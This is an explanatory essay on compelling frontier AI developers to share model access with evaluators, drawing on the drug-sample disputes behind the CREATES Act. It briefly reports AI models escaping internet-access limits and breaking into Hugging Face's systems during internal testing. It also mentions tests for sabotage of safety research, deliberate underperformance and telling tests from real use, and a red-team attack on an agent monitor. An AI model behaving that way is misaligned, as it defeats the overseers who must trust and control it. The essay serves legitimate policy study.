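# Should frontier AI developers be compelled to give competitors and independent evaluators access to their models for safety testing?

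## What model access is and why outsiders ask for it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their own staff, and sometimes outsiders, run safety evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone do serious harm and how it behaves when it works unsupervised. A tester needs access to the model, and at present the developer decides who gets it, on what terms and for how long. Whether the law should take part of that decision away from the developer is an open question. The closest precedent is in the pharmaceutical industry, where US law already forces some companies to sell their product to a competitor for testing.

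### What a safety evaluation tests

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model could do if misused. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes one from the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. A panel of experts worked through biological scenarios they had designed, from start to finish, using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which answers any request, including harmful ones. They scored how useful its guidance would be to an expert and to a novice. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model could bring a motivated beginner materially closer to carrying out the work.

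A behaviour test examines what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, placed four models in the role of research assistant inside a simulated AI lab and watched for sabotage of safety research. The institute also checked whether the models could distinguish a test from real use, since a model that can may behave well only when tested.

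The two tests need different things from the developer. OpenAI's experts needed a version of the model that would answer their questions, while AISI needed a convincing imitation of a lab's working environment.

### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts model access by depth, from only querying a model to seeing all of its inner workings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) covers access to a company's records and staff.

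| Level | What the tester receives | What the tester can find out | Main risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | The model's answers, usually through an API, the interface through which programs query it | How the model responds to ordinary and hostile requests | Small |
| Safeguards removed | A helpful-only version, filters switched off, often with the model's written reasoning | What the model could do if someone broke its safeguards; whether a low score means inability or refusal | Misuse of an unguarded model |
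| Partial internals | The probability of each next piece of text; the ability to train the model further | How often rare behaviour occurs; whether further training brings out hidden abilities | Clues to the model's design |
| Full internals | The numerical signals inside the model as it works | Whether the model hides abilities or deliberately underperforms | Reconstruction or theft of the model |
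| Records and staff | Training records, incident logs, monitoring systems, interviews | Whether the company's safeguards work and whether it keeps its own rules | Loss of trade secrets |

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues count a helpful-only version as black-box access because the tester still only sends inputs and reads outputs. But a developer has to deliberately provide that version, so for legal purposes it belongs with deeper access, meaning everything beyond querying the ordinary model.

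Testers with deeper access to a model can prove more about it. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A black-box tester would have to collect about 30,000 answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. A tester who can read the probability the model assigns to each piece of that answer can multiply those probabilities to get the answer's likelihood from a single pass. These probabilities also help a skilled reader infer the model's size and architecture, which the developer would rather keep secret.

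Researchers largely agree that deeper access than black-box is valuable for safety testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued this early, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as settled among academics, while conceding some loss of security and efficiency. Black-box access does let the tester examine the system as it actually behaves, a merit its critics can understate. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) recommends it as the legal minimum partly for this reason. The same paper points out that, leaving resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. This matters much more when the auditor is a competitor than when the auditor has no wish to build such a system.

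As of January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tested a closed model (one whose developer keeps the trained model to itself) with full access to its internals.

### Released and unreleased models

Anyone with an account can query a released model, but the developer's filters and usage limits can hide what the model is able to do, and testers find any danger only after customers have the product. Pre-release access lets testers look for dangers before then, without the filters and limits if the developer agrees to lift them.

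Many evaluators now think that even testing just before release comes too late. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". Developers use their strongest models internally, often for months, to write code and do research. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models under internal test got around limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of the final version could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to work inside developers, but the timing of the incident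 supports it.

Developers can voluntarily give outsiders access to unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. A legal right to test models only after they go on sale would not cover these internal models.

### Who asks for access

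A rival frontier developer is probably the best-equipped tester. It has trained similar models, knows where they tend to fail and has the computing power for large experiments, which few others have. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it simulated an attacker who retrains the model for biological or cyber attacks. It asked outside assessors to review this work rather than repeat it because, it said, the necessary infrastructure and expertise are uncommon outside the major labs. A rival could have repeated the work. But a rival gains customers if the model does badly, and could use its access to study design choices or to train its own model on the answers (distillation).

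Independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo, test models but don't sell competing ones. They know a great deal about testing but less about a model than its developer does, and they want findings they can publish. The risk in giving them access is mainly that information will leak. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Anthropic has nonetheless trusted an evaluator with material that it would not let a rival read. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it let METR see sensitive evidence about how far AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

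Governments form a third group. A public tester such as AISI does the work of an independent evaluator, but it belongs to a state, which may hold classified knowledge of weapons and cyber threats that private bodies lack. A state wants to protect the public and may also want to regulate the developer or buy from it. It could also misuse access, for instance by using a model without safeguards for offensive cyber operations or by favouring a domestic company. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless gave AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), details of how their safeguards work and where they are known to be weak.

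Given these differences, it would make little sense for all three groups to have the same level of access. If competitors had access deep enough for a serious independent evaluation, they would learn commercial secrets.

### Why developers control access

A closed model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, so others can query it only through an interface that the developer provides. Developers can also use contracts to control what testers may say. In excerpts that OpenAI published from its agreements, confidential information includes unreleased models and their outputs, and testers must get written approval before they publish. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpts do not limit refusals to those two grounds.

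Developers also have sound reasons for caution. A malicious tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and a careless one could leak a method for defeating the safeguards. Supervising testers takes staff time and may delay a release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think that developers can manage most of these problems with temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and interfaces that keep the model on the developer's servers. They add that companies often volunteer for outside assessments, so the benefits may well outweigh the drawbacks. This inference is weak because companies that volunteer can choose testers and terms that suit them, while compulsion would bring in testers they did not choose.

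Developers voluntarily opened up further in the autumn of 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report that six US companies signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments on September 29. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Nobody could hold Altman to that promise, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes independent evaluation as dependent on the goodwill of a few companies.

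### Why developers' own tests may not settle the matter

Developers test their models extensively and know them better than anyone else. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the basic case for outside testing, which is that developers also have a conflict of interest and blind spots. The company that judges whether a model is safe to release also earns money from releasing it, and its safety team may come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. Even without such pressure, people who work closely together can develop the same assumptions and stop voicing doubts.

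Publishing more information would help only in part, because some details would assist attackers or competitors and others mean little to readers without expertise. Brundage and colleagues therefore want qualified outsiders to examine the confidential material and publish their conclusions, much as financial auditors do. Several of these authors work for organisations that carry out evaluations and would gain from such a system, so what outsiders have found deserves more weight than the argument from principle.

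That record is short but favourable. Brundage and colleagues report that tests by AISI and CAISI before release found safety problems that developers then addressed. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing pre-release tests missed unwanted behaviour that appeared in internal use. OpenAI's own monitoring caught that behaviour, so the episode shows a gap in those tests but doesn't prove that an outsider would have found it. The evidence supports outside testing as an addition to the developer's own. It is less useful for deciding whether such testing must be compelled, since developers consented to each of these outside tests.

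### The drug precedent and the questions for AI

A company that wants to sell a generic drug must show the US Food and Drug Administration that its copy is equivalent to the original, so it needs samples of the original to test against. The brand-name manufacturer has a motive to refuse to sell them, because a successful test brings a cheaper competitor to market, and some manufacturers did refuse. Antitrust suits were a slow remedy, and in December 2019 Congress passed the CREATES Act, which lets a generic company sue for samples.

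The Act created a duty to supply, a legal obligation to sell or give access to a qualified requester on set terms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) favoured a safe harbour, which does less. It protects good-faith testers from lawsuits or the loss of their accounts, but does not require a developer to give them access to a model it has withheld.

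The comparison with drugs is imperfect. A generic company cannot enter the market without the brand company's product, whereas a frontier developer can sell its own model without testing anyone else's, so the argument for compelled access to AI models has to rest mainly on safety. The first question is whether the law should compel access at all, now that developers have begun to grant more of it voluntarily. If it should, the next questions are whether the right belongs to rivals, independent evaluators, governments or some combination of them, how deep the access should go, and whether it should include unreleased models. The legal route could be existing antitrust law, a regulator's testing requirements or a new statute modeled on the CREATES Act.

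## How brand drugmakers withheld samples from generic companies

Generic companies need samples because of how US law approves copies of drugs. The brand company, which first brings a drug to market, has to run long and expensive trials to show that the drug is safe and effective. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 lets a later company skip most of that work by filing an abbreviated application, which relies on the brand company's evidence and adds proof that its copy is equivalent to the brand drug.

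### Why the test needs the original drug

A generic company must show that its copy is bioequivalent to the brand drug. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, explained this standard in a 2014 court brief. The copy must contain the same active ingredient in the same dosage and form, and the body must absorb it at a similar rate and to a similar extent. In a typical study, volunteers take the copy and the brand drug on separate occasions, and researchers compare the drug levels in their blood. The same people have to take both products because absorption varies a good deal from person to person, which makes the brand company's old measurements a poor substitute.

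A generic company usually needs 1,500 to 5,000 units of the brand drug, according to Gottlieb in *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D., on new agency efforts*. Volunteers in the study swallow only a small part of that. The FDA also expects the company to keep some of the brand drug after the study ends, according to Brennan (2019) in *FDA Updates List of Brand Name Companies Blocking Generic Applicants*.

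Suppose a company runs two studies of a capsule with 40 people in each, one on fasting volunteers and one after a meal. Each volunteer takes one brand capsule, for a total of 80. If a full round of quality tests uses 100 capsules and the company has to store enough for five rounds per study, it needs another 1,000. Laboratory comparisons and repeat runs use 420 more, bringing the order to 1,500, the bottom of Gottlieb's range.

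Mylan (2014), a generic company, told a court that Celgene charged $430 a dose for its cancer drug Revlimid. At that price, an order of 1,500 units would bring in $645,000, and an order of 5,000 units would bring in $2.15 million. A brand company that refuses such an order either has a reason unrelated to profit or expects to earn more by refusing.

A brand drugmaker could well earn more by withholding samples from generic companies. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the first generic version of a drug usually sells for 20 to 30 per cent less than the original, and once several companies compete the discount reaches 85 per cent or more. State laws speed up the brand's loss of sales by letting pharmacists substitute the generic when a doctor has prescribed the brand.

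A patent does not entitle the brand company to stop the testing. Under the 1984 Act, making or using a patented drug to prepare an FDA application is not infringement. Without this exemption, generic companies would have to wait for the patent to expire before they began testing, and the brand company would keep its monopoly for as long as testing and approval took. Withholding samples can also extend the monopoly beyond the patent's expiry by delaying the testing.

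### How a request for samples fails

A generic company normally buys the brand drug from a wholesaler, without needing the brand company's permission. That changes when the brand company allows only chosen pharmacies or distributors to handle the drug.

The FDA requires some of these closed networks. Since 2007 it has had statutory power to demand a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety programme meant to ensure that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Some involve little more than a leaflet for patients, while others restrict who may prescribe, dispense or receive the drug. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Judge rules Mylan monopoly suit against Celgene can continue* (2015) describes the rules for Revlimid, which can cause birth defects. Only certified prescribers and pharmacies could supply it, and only to patients enrolled in a strict contraception programme. A generic company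 that wanted a few thousand capsules for a laboratory belonged to none of these groups.

Other networks had no regulatory basis. Some brand companies chose to write limits into their contracts with wholesalers and specialty pharmacies. Shen (2019), in *The CREATES Act of 2019 and Lowering Drug Prices*, a briefing for Congress, found no statute or regulation that specifically prohibited this. The practice seems to have been common. When the FDA published a list of 52 drugs that generic companies had trouble obtaining, just under half were under a restrictive REMS, according to Mezher (2018), in *FDA Begins Naming Firms Accused of Stalling Generic Competitors*. For the others, the agency could only tell the generic company that no federal rule prevented a sale and refer the complaint to the FTC.

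Generic companies that could not buy samples from wholesalers had to ask the brand company for them. *Overview*, Coleman's presentation for the FDA, lists the replies that generic companies reported. Some brand companies argued that the REMS forbade the sale or that they had no obligation to sell. Others agreed in principle, then set conditions that the generic company found difficult or impossible to meet. A slow negotiation helped the brand company almost as much as a refusal, because the brand company kept the market to itself in the meantime.

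Congress anticipated some of this in the 2007 law, which bars companies from using a REMS to "block or delay" a generic application. But as Shen points out, the law gave the FDA no procedure for enforcing the ban and gave generic companies no right to sue over it. An early version of the bill would have required brand companies to supply samples for testing, but Congress removed that provision.

The FDA improvised a partial remedy. A generic company could send the agency its study plan, and the FDA would check whether the plan protected people as well as the REMS did. If it did, the FDA told the generic company so by letter. The generic company could then ask for a second letter, called a safety determination letter, telling the brand company that the FDA would not treat a sale for this purpose as a breach of the REMS. This removed the brand company's regulatory excuse for refusing but did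 not require it to sell.

### Celgene, thalidomide and lenalidomide

Celgene's two drugs, Thalomid and Revlimid, are the best-documented example, and the one in which a brand company's safety argument is most credible. Companies sold thalidomide in the mid-twentieth century as a sleeping pill and morning sickness treatment, and it caused severe deformities in the children of women who took it. In July 1998 the FDA let Celgene sell it as Thalomid for a complication of leprosy, on condition that the company distribute it through a strict safety programme called S.T.E.P.S. Doctors later also used it against multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Revlimid, whose active ingredient lenalidomide is chemically related to thalidomide, followed in 2005 with a similar programme.

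Mylan began to develop a generic version of Thalomid in September 2003 and found that wholesalers could not supply the brand-name drug. The table follows the account in *Mylan Pharmaceuticals v. Celgene Corporation* (Salas, 2014), a federal judge's ruling on whether Mylan's later lawsuit could proceed. At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so this account is Mylan's version of events.

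| Date | Event | Months since first request |
|---|---|---|
| October 2004 | Mylan asks for Thalomid through an intermediary | 0 |
| June 2005 | Celgene replies that it does not sell through intermediaries | 8 |
| December 2005 | Celgene, now dealing with Mylan directly, says it needs the FDA's agreement | 14 |
| January 2006 | Mylan asks the FDA to authorise the sale | 15 |
| September 2007 | The FDA finds Mylan's study plans acceptable | 35 |
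| January 2008 | Celgene declines to supply samples and requests ten categories of information | 39 |
| June 2008 | The companies sign a confidentiality agreement and Mylan sends its documents | 44 |
| October 2008 | Celgene sends a second request for information | 48 |
| April 2009 | The companies agree on indemnity terms and Mylan answers the second request | 54 |
| June 2009 | Celgene asks for more about Mylan's insurance | 56 |

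Mylan gave up negotiating after that, without having received a capsule. On this account, Celgene never sent a final refusal, but it asked for something more in each reply and its grounds shifted. In 2005 the obstacle was the FDA's permission. After the FDA found the study plans acceptable, Celgene said that its concerns were "independent of FDA's regulatory oversight". It asked Mylan for disaster recovery plans and five years of information on inspections of Mylan's factories, among other things. Mylan complained that these new questions had little to do with handling samples.

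Celgene was not responsible for all of the delay. The FDA stage took 20 months, including about a year before the agency gave its first comments. Mylan took six months to answer the second request for information.

The Revlimid dispute was similar but shorter. By its own account, Mylan first asked Celgene for samples in May 2013, after spending several years on its safety plans, although summaries of the case often date the dispute from 2009, when Mylan started work on a copy. The FDA approved the safety plans in July 2013. In March 2014 Mylan sent Celgene a signed indemnity agreement and a deadline. Celgene answered with eight more categories of questions, and Mylan then sued.

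Celgene allegedly refused to supply other generic companies too. Health insurers and firms pursuing insurers' claims later sued Celgene over the prices they had paid, and a court summarised their allegations in a 2024 opinion dismissing the suits. The opinion is attached to Sanofi's *Defendants' Notice of Supplemental Authority in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2024), a filing in a separate case. According to the plaintiffs, Celgene refused to supply Thalomid to Lannett and Exela in 2006, Watson in 2009 and Sandoz in 2012. It refused to supply Revlimid to Dr. Reddy's in 2008 and 2009, Watson and Teva in 2009 and Sandoz in 2012. Lannett and Exela, like Mylan, had FDA approval to buy Thalomid.

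A few companies managed to apply without the brand drugmaker's samples. Natco, an Indian firm, did so for generic Revlimid in September 2010, and Celgene later accused it in court of having obtained the drug improperly. Celgene also sued Natco for patent infringement, and under their settlement Natco could not begin selling until March 2022, and then only in limited amounts. The FDA has likewise given a generic thalidomide only tentative approval because a patent on Thalomid was still in force. Even if Celgene had supplied every company that asked, patents might still have kept most of them off the market for years, so it is hard to say how much difference withholding samples made.

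### How common it was and what it cost

The FDA published its list of complaints on 17 May 2018. The list included 164 inquiries from generic companies about the 52 drugs, and the agency had by then sent 21 safety determination letters, according to Citeline's *REMS Abuse Website*. Celgene accounted for 31 inquiries and Actelion, the maker of the lung drug Tracleer, for 26, together about a third of the total. Gilead and Novartis accounted for 11 each.

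These figures are rough. Generic companies had an interest in complaining, and the FDA said that it had not independently investigated or confirmed their reports. The count could also be too low, since a company that expected a refusal might never have started work on a copy. Citeline's *Industry peers among FDA access-denial list* noted that the almost 40 firms on the FDA's list included Teva and Mylan, generic companies that also own some original products. The FDA took the list down after the CREATES Act passed, and said in *Access to Product Samples* that the list had served its purpose.

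Parties with different interests estimated the cost. The most neutral estimate came from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a publicly funded agency that forecasts how bills affect the federal budget. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Creating and Restoring Equal Access to Equivalent Samples Act of 2019* (2019) includes this estimate. The CBO expected the bill to bring generic drugs to market earlier on average, which would lower federal spending on medicines and health insurance subsidies. It estimated that the bill would reduce the federal deficit by a total of $3.9 billion from 2019 to 2029, starting with $55 million in 2021 and levelling off at around $600 million a year by the end of the period.

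That figure only approximates the annual cost of withheld samples. It is too low in that it leaves out most of what private insurers and patients would save. But it also includes the effect of a second reform in the same bill, which raises the figure by making it easier for a generic company to run its own safety programme instead of sharing the brand company's.

The committee's report also cites a 2018 paper by Alex Brill, *Unrealized Savings from the Misuse of REMS and Non-REMS Barriers*. The generic manufacturers' trade association, whose members stood to gain from the bill, hosted the paper on its website. The committee used the paper as evidence that brand companies were obstructing competitors, and relied on the CBO for dollar figures.

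### The brand companies' reasons

Celgene said it did supply samples to generic companies that could satisfy its "safety, reputational, business, and liability concerns". Mylan disputed Celgene's examples, pointing out that one of the companies, Lannett, had to sue before Celgene would supply it.

The safety concern was real, but the FDA was well placed to judge it and had done so. The agency wrote in 2007 that it did not intend S.T.E.P.S. to keep generic companies from obtaining Thalomid for testing. Mylan proposed to test thalidomide only on vasectomised men and on women who could not become pregnant, which removes most of the danger to a fetus, though laboratory staff would still need protection. Celgene also allegedly gave its drugs to research organisations outside the safety programmes and let a firm that gathered intelligence on competitors handle thalidomide without safety training,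 though no trial has tested this allegation. If it is true, it is hard to believe that Celgene withheld samples from Mylan for safety reasons.

Liability is a harder issue. If a generic company mishandled the drug and someone was hurt, the victim might well sue the drug's maker, and the scandal could damage a product that cancer patients relied on. An FDA letter offered no protection against either. Mylan promised to cover any liability arising from its studies, but that promise depended on its ability to pay, so Celgene had reason to ask about insurance. It had less reason to ask for years of factory inspections, because the FDA already carried those out.

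The brand companies' remaining argument was that a private firm may ordinarily choose its customers, whatever the drug. US antitrust law has long applied that rule even to monopolists dealing with their competitors. Gottlieb insisted that "a path to securing samples of brand drugs" should always exist, but the FDA did not claim the power to compel a sale and left unfair competition to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). By June 2014, the FTC had investigated such restrictions for several years without bringing a case. Instead, it argued that withholding samples could break antitrust law in some circumstances, without supporting a general duty to sell. Generic companies had to persuade the courts that those circumstances applied to them.

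## The antitrust suits over drug samples

Generic companies that sued for samples relied mainly on section 2 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 statute at the core of US antitrust law. Section 2 forbids a company to monopolise a market or try to, but not simply to have a monopoly. It rarely obliges a monopolist to help a competitor, so the generic companies had to argue that their cases fell within a narrow exception. Several courts allowed such suits to proceed, but most of those suits were settled, years after the companies first requested samples.

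### What a plaintiff has to prove

A plaintiff claiming monopolisation must show that the defendant has monopoly power in a relevant market and that it acquired or kept that power wilfully, rather than through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Lawyers call the second element anticompetitive or exclusionary conduct. A private plaintiff must also show that this conduct injured it.

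The first element caused the generic companies less trouble, and most of the argument was about conduct. The generic companies defined the market as the brand drug plus its generic copies, which made the brand company the only seller. Courts are often sceptical of one-product markets, and Celgene argued that other medicines competed with its own. Actelion, however, did not dispute that it had monopoly power.

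On conduct, the law starts from a private company's right to choose its customers, which the Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. Colgate* (1919). The Court later found limits to that right. In 1973 it held that Otter Tail, a power company, broke section 2 by refusing to carry electricity over its lines for some customers while doing so for others.

*Aspen Skiing* (1985) is the leading case for plaintiffs. The company that owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains had for years offered a joint pass with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement, then refused to sell lift tickets to its rival even at the retail price. The Court found no normal business purpose for this. The larger company had given up immediate sales to weaken a competitor, which suggested it expected to profit later from having less competition.

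The Court narrowed the exception in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A 1996 statute required Verizon to open its local telephone network to competitors, and a competitor's customer sued under antitrust law because Verizon did so badly. The Court rejected the claim and placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of section 2. Verizon had never dealt with these competitors voluntarily, so the Court could infer little about its motives from its poor performance under compulsion. Verizon also had not refused them something it sold to the public. The Court worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and would leave judges to set prices and terms, a job better suited to a regulator.

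The drug cases fall between *Aspen Skiing* and *Trinko*. Brand companies had usually never sold samples to the generic company suing them, which favoured the brand companies. But they sold the same capsules to other people at a known price, and the generic companies offered to pay it. Much therefore depended on whether a plaintiff must prove a prior course of dealing, or whether such dealing is only one kind of evidence that a refusal was anticompetitive. Shen found the courts divided, and pointed out that the stricter view would leave most generic companies with no antitrust remedy.

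A practical argument for the stricter view is that a past bargain gives the court a price and terms that both sides once accepted, so it does not have to invent them. In the sample cases, though, the market price could serve the same purpose.

Some generic companies also argued that the brand drug was an "essential facility", an idea that lower courts developed for things like railway terminals and telephone networks. In the usual formulation a plaintiff must prove four things:

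- a monopolist controls the facility;
- a competitor cannot reasonably duplicate it;
- the monopolist has denied the competitor its use;
- the monopolist could feasibly have provided it.

Drug samples fit the description of an essential facility well, since a generic company cannot compare its product with the brand drug without them. The argument's weakness is the essential facilities doctrine itself, which the Supreme Court declined either to recognise or to reject in *Trinko*. Mylan made the argument against Celgene, but the court let its case proceed on ordinary refusal-to-deal grounds instead.

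### Actelion v. Apotex

Lannett brought an early sample case over Thalomid in 2008. A Pennsylvania court refused to dismiss it in March 2011 but gave no reasons, so the ruling offered later plaintiffs little guidance.

In the next dispute, the brand company, Actelion, sued first. Generic companies had been asking for samples of its lung drug Tracleer since June 2010, and had offered to pay the market price and follow its safety programme. In September 2012 Actelion asked a federal court in New Jersey to declare that it did not have to supply them. GaBI Online's *US FTC sides with generics makers over drug samples* (2013) reports that Apotex and Roxane responded with antitrust counterclaims, which Actavis later joined. They also wanted samples of a second drug, Zavesca, whose distribution Actelion had chosen to restrict. According to FDA Law Blog's *FTC Chimes In On Restricted Distribution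 and Generic Competition*, Actelion claimed a "fundamental right" to decide whom it supplied.

The Federal Trade Commission filed an amicus brief, a submission from an outsider to the case, in March 2013. The agency argued that brand companies may improperly use restricted distribution to hold back generic competition, and it asked the court to consider how drug regulation differs from the rules in other industries. The difference matters because a firm in most industries can enter a market without handling its competitor's product.

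In October 2013 Judge Noel Hillman allowed the counterclaims to proceed. He said the generic companies might well win if they proved that Actelion had used the safety programme, exclusive distribution contracts and its refusals to supply samples together to prolong a monopoly, and that safety was not its real motive. He did not require them to show that Actelion had dealt with them before, because the result in *Aspen Skiing* had also depended on other facts, such as the defendant's refusal to sell even at retail price.

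The parties then settled, and Actelion agreed to sell Tracleer to some of the generic companies, more than three years after the first request. No court decided whether Actelion had broken the law by refusing. The patent expired in November 2015, but generic versions did not reach the market until 2019.

### Mylan v. Celgene

Mylan sued Celgene in April 2014 over Thalomid and Revlimid. In its June 2014 brief, the FTC (2014) again took no position on the facts, but argued that Supreme Court precedent did not bar Mylan's claims. It added that the system Congress created for generic drugs cannot work unless generic companies can obtain samples. The agency also discussed section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade and could apply to a brand company's contracts with its distributors.

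Celgene replied that a duty to deal requires both a prior course of dealing and a sacrifice of profit, and that Mylan had alleged neither. It also claimed that its patents gave it the right to refuse to sell.

In her December 2014 decision, *Oral Opinion*, Judge Esther Salas of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey treated prior dealing as relevant but not essential to Mylan's section 2 claim against Celgene. She read *Trinko* as giving weight to past dealing because ending a profitable arrangement suggests a willingness to lose money now to harm competition later, and she reasoned that other facts could suggest the same willingness. Mylan alleged that Celgene sold the drugs at retail, supplied research organisations and had no legitimate reason to treat Mylan differently, and Salas found these allegations sufficient for the claim to continue. The patents did not defeat the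 claim either, since Mylan might challenge them, design a copy that did not infringe them, or lose sales because it could not enter the market as soon as they expired.

She dismissed the section 1 claims. Mylan had pointed to Celgene's contracts with distributors and pharmacies, but had not alleged that those firms knew of a plan to exclude generic companies or stood to gain from one. The contracts appeared to exist mainly to run the safety programmes.

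Celgene sought an immediate appeal to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, but the court refused to hear it, Law360's *3rd Circ. Declines To Hear Mylan, Celgene Antitrust Fight* reports. The WLF, a legal foundation that opposed the ruling, said five other federal appeals courts had rejected the theory Salas accepted. Salas had considered the decision of one of them, the Second Circuit, and thought it still depended on whether the company had sacrificed profit. The Third Circuit could have answered the question for its own region, but the case never returned to it.

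After the two sides exchanged evidence, Celgene asked Salas to rule in its favour without a trial. According to *Partial Win Likely For Celgene In Mylan Antitrust Suit* (Wichert, 2017), Salas indicated at a December 2017 hearing that Celgene could probably be liable only for what it did after the FDA approved Mylan's testing plans. Her October 2018 ruling let at least that part of the case go to a jury. Saiber (2018), a law firm that represented Mylan, called the ruling a defeat for Celgene and said that damages could reach hundreds of millions of dollars. But a cut-off at FDA approval would exclude almost the first three years of the Thalomid dispute.

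Celgene agreed to pay Mylan $62 million to settle the case before a jury trial set for October 2019, as it was about to merge with Bristol-Myers Squibb, according to Fierce Pharma's *Wiping its slate ahead of BMS buy, Celgene to pay $117M*.

### Suits by those who paid for the drugs

Insurers, employers and union health funds pay for a large share of US prescriptions, so they could bring their own claims that withheld samples had kept prices high. In 2014 a bricklayers' union health fund brought a class action over Thalomid and Revlimid. It alleged that Celgene had withheld samples and had also obstructed generic companies through patent litigation and by tying up supplies of thalidomide's active ingredient. Salas allowed the suit to proceed in 2015, and in 2019 Celgene agreed to settle it for $55 million.

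Some large insurers sued separately and fared worse. Salas dismissed their claims in June 2024. According to WilmerHale's *The Interplay Key Decisions at the Intersection of Antitrust and Life Sciences* (2024), she found that Celgene had no prior course of dealing with the generic companies, so it had no obligation to supply them. She also found that, given how dangerous the drugs were, Celgene had a legitimate reason to refuse companies whose testing plans lacked FDA approval. The second ground is consistent with her earlier rulings in Mylan's case, but the first is hard to reconcile with her 2014 view that a plaintiff could succeed without prior dealing. The insurers amended their claims, and Law360's *In re Revlimid & Thalomid Purchaser Antitrust Litigation* lists a further ruling, on a side issue, in May 2026.

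A class action over Tracleer went the other way. The plaintiffs sued in November 2018, lost in 2019 because the judge thought they had sued too late, and won on appeal in 2021. Three months after Salas dismissed the insurers' case, Chief Judge George Russell refused to rule for Actelion without a trial. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) lists the evidence that made him doubt Actelion's safety argument:

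- an internal presentation had listed regulatory requirements among the ways to preserve the product's value after it lost exclusivity;
- Actelion had given Tracleer to academic researchers without making them follow the safety programme;
- in an email to Apotex, Actelion had written that its right to refuse was "not premised on the existence" of that programme.

Russell thought that a jury could find that refusing to sell at the market price made no economic sense except as a way to keep a monopoly. He noted that his appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, had never required prior dealing. He distinguished the Revlimid dismissal because Salas had ruled on the complaint alone. The two judges also differed on method. Salas examined each alleged act separately and, having found none unlawful, found no unlawful scheme. The Fourth Circuit had told its trial courts to consider a firm's exclusionary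 efforts as a whole.

Actelion settled for $65 million shortly before a trial due to begin in March 2026, and Russell gave final approval on July 1. Cohen Milstein's *Eve-of-Trial $65M Settlement Preliminarily Approved* (2026) puts this at nearly half of a conservative estimate of the class's losses. The firm represented the plaintiffs and had reason to present the result favorably, but even by its figures Actelion repaid only about half of those losses.

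### FTC v. Vyera

The FTC and state attorneys general brought their own case over blocked samples in January 2020. The case concerned Daraprim, which treats toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection that can kill people with weak immune systems. Vyera, then called Turing and run by Martin Shkreli, had bought the US rights in 2015 and raised the price from $17.50 to $750 a tablet. Daraprim dated from the 1950s and no patent protected it. The FDA had not required a restrictive safety programme for the drug, so Vyera could not use one as an excuse for blocking samples.

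Vyera and its parent company settled in December 2021 for up to $40 million. Shkreli stood trial that month before Judge Denise Cote, without a jury. She found that he had obstructed generic companies. Vyera's contracts limited resale by distributors and pharmacies, so that generic companies could not get enough tablets for the FDA's tests. Exclusive supply agreements also kept them from buying the active ingredient from its two most important makers. Cote concluded that the scheme had delayed generic competition by at least 18 months.

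In January 2022 Judge Denise Cote held Shkreli liable for $64.6 million, her estimate of the profit from the scheme, and banned him from the pharmaceutical industry for life. The Second Circuit affirmed the judgment in January 2024.

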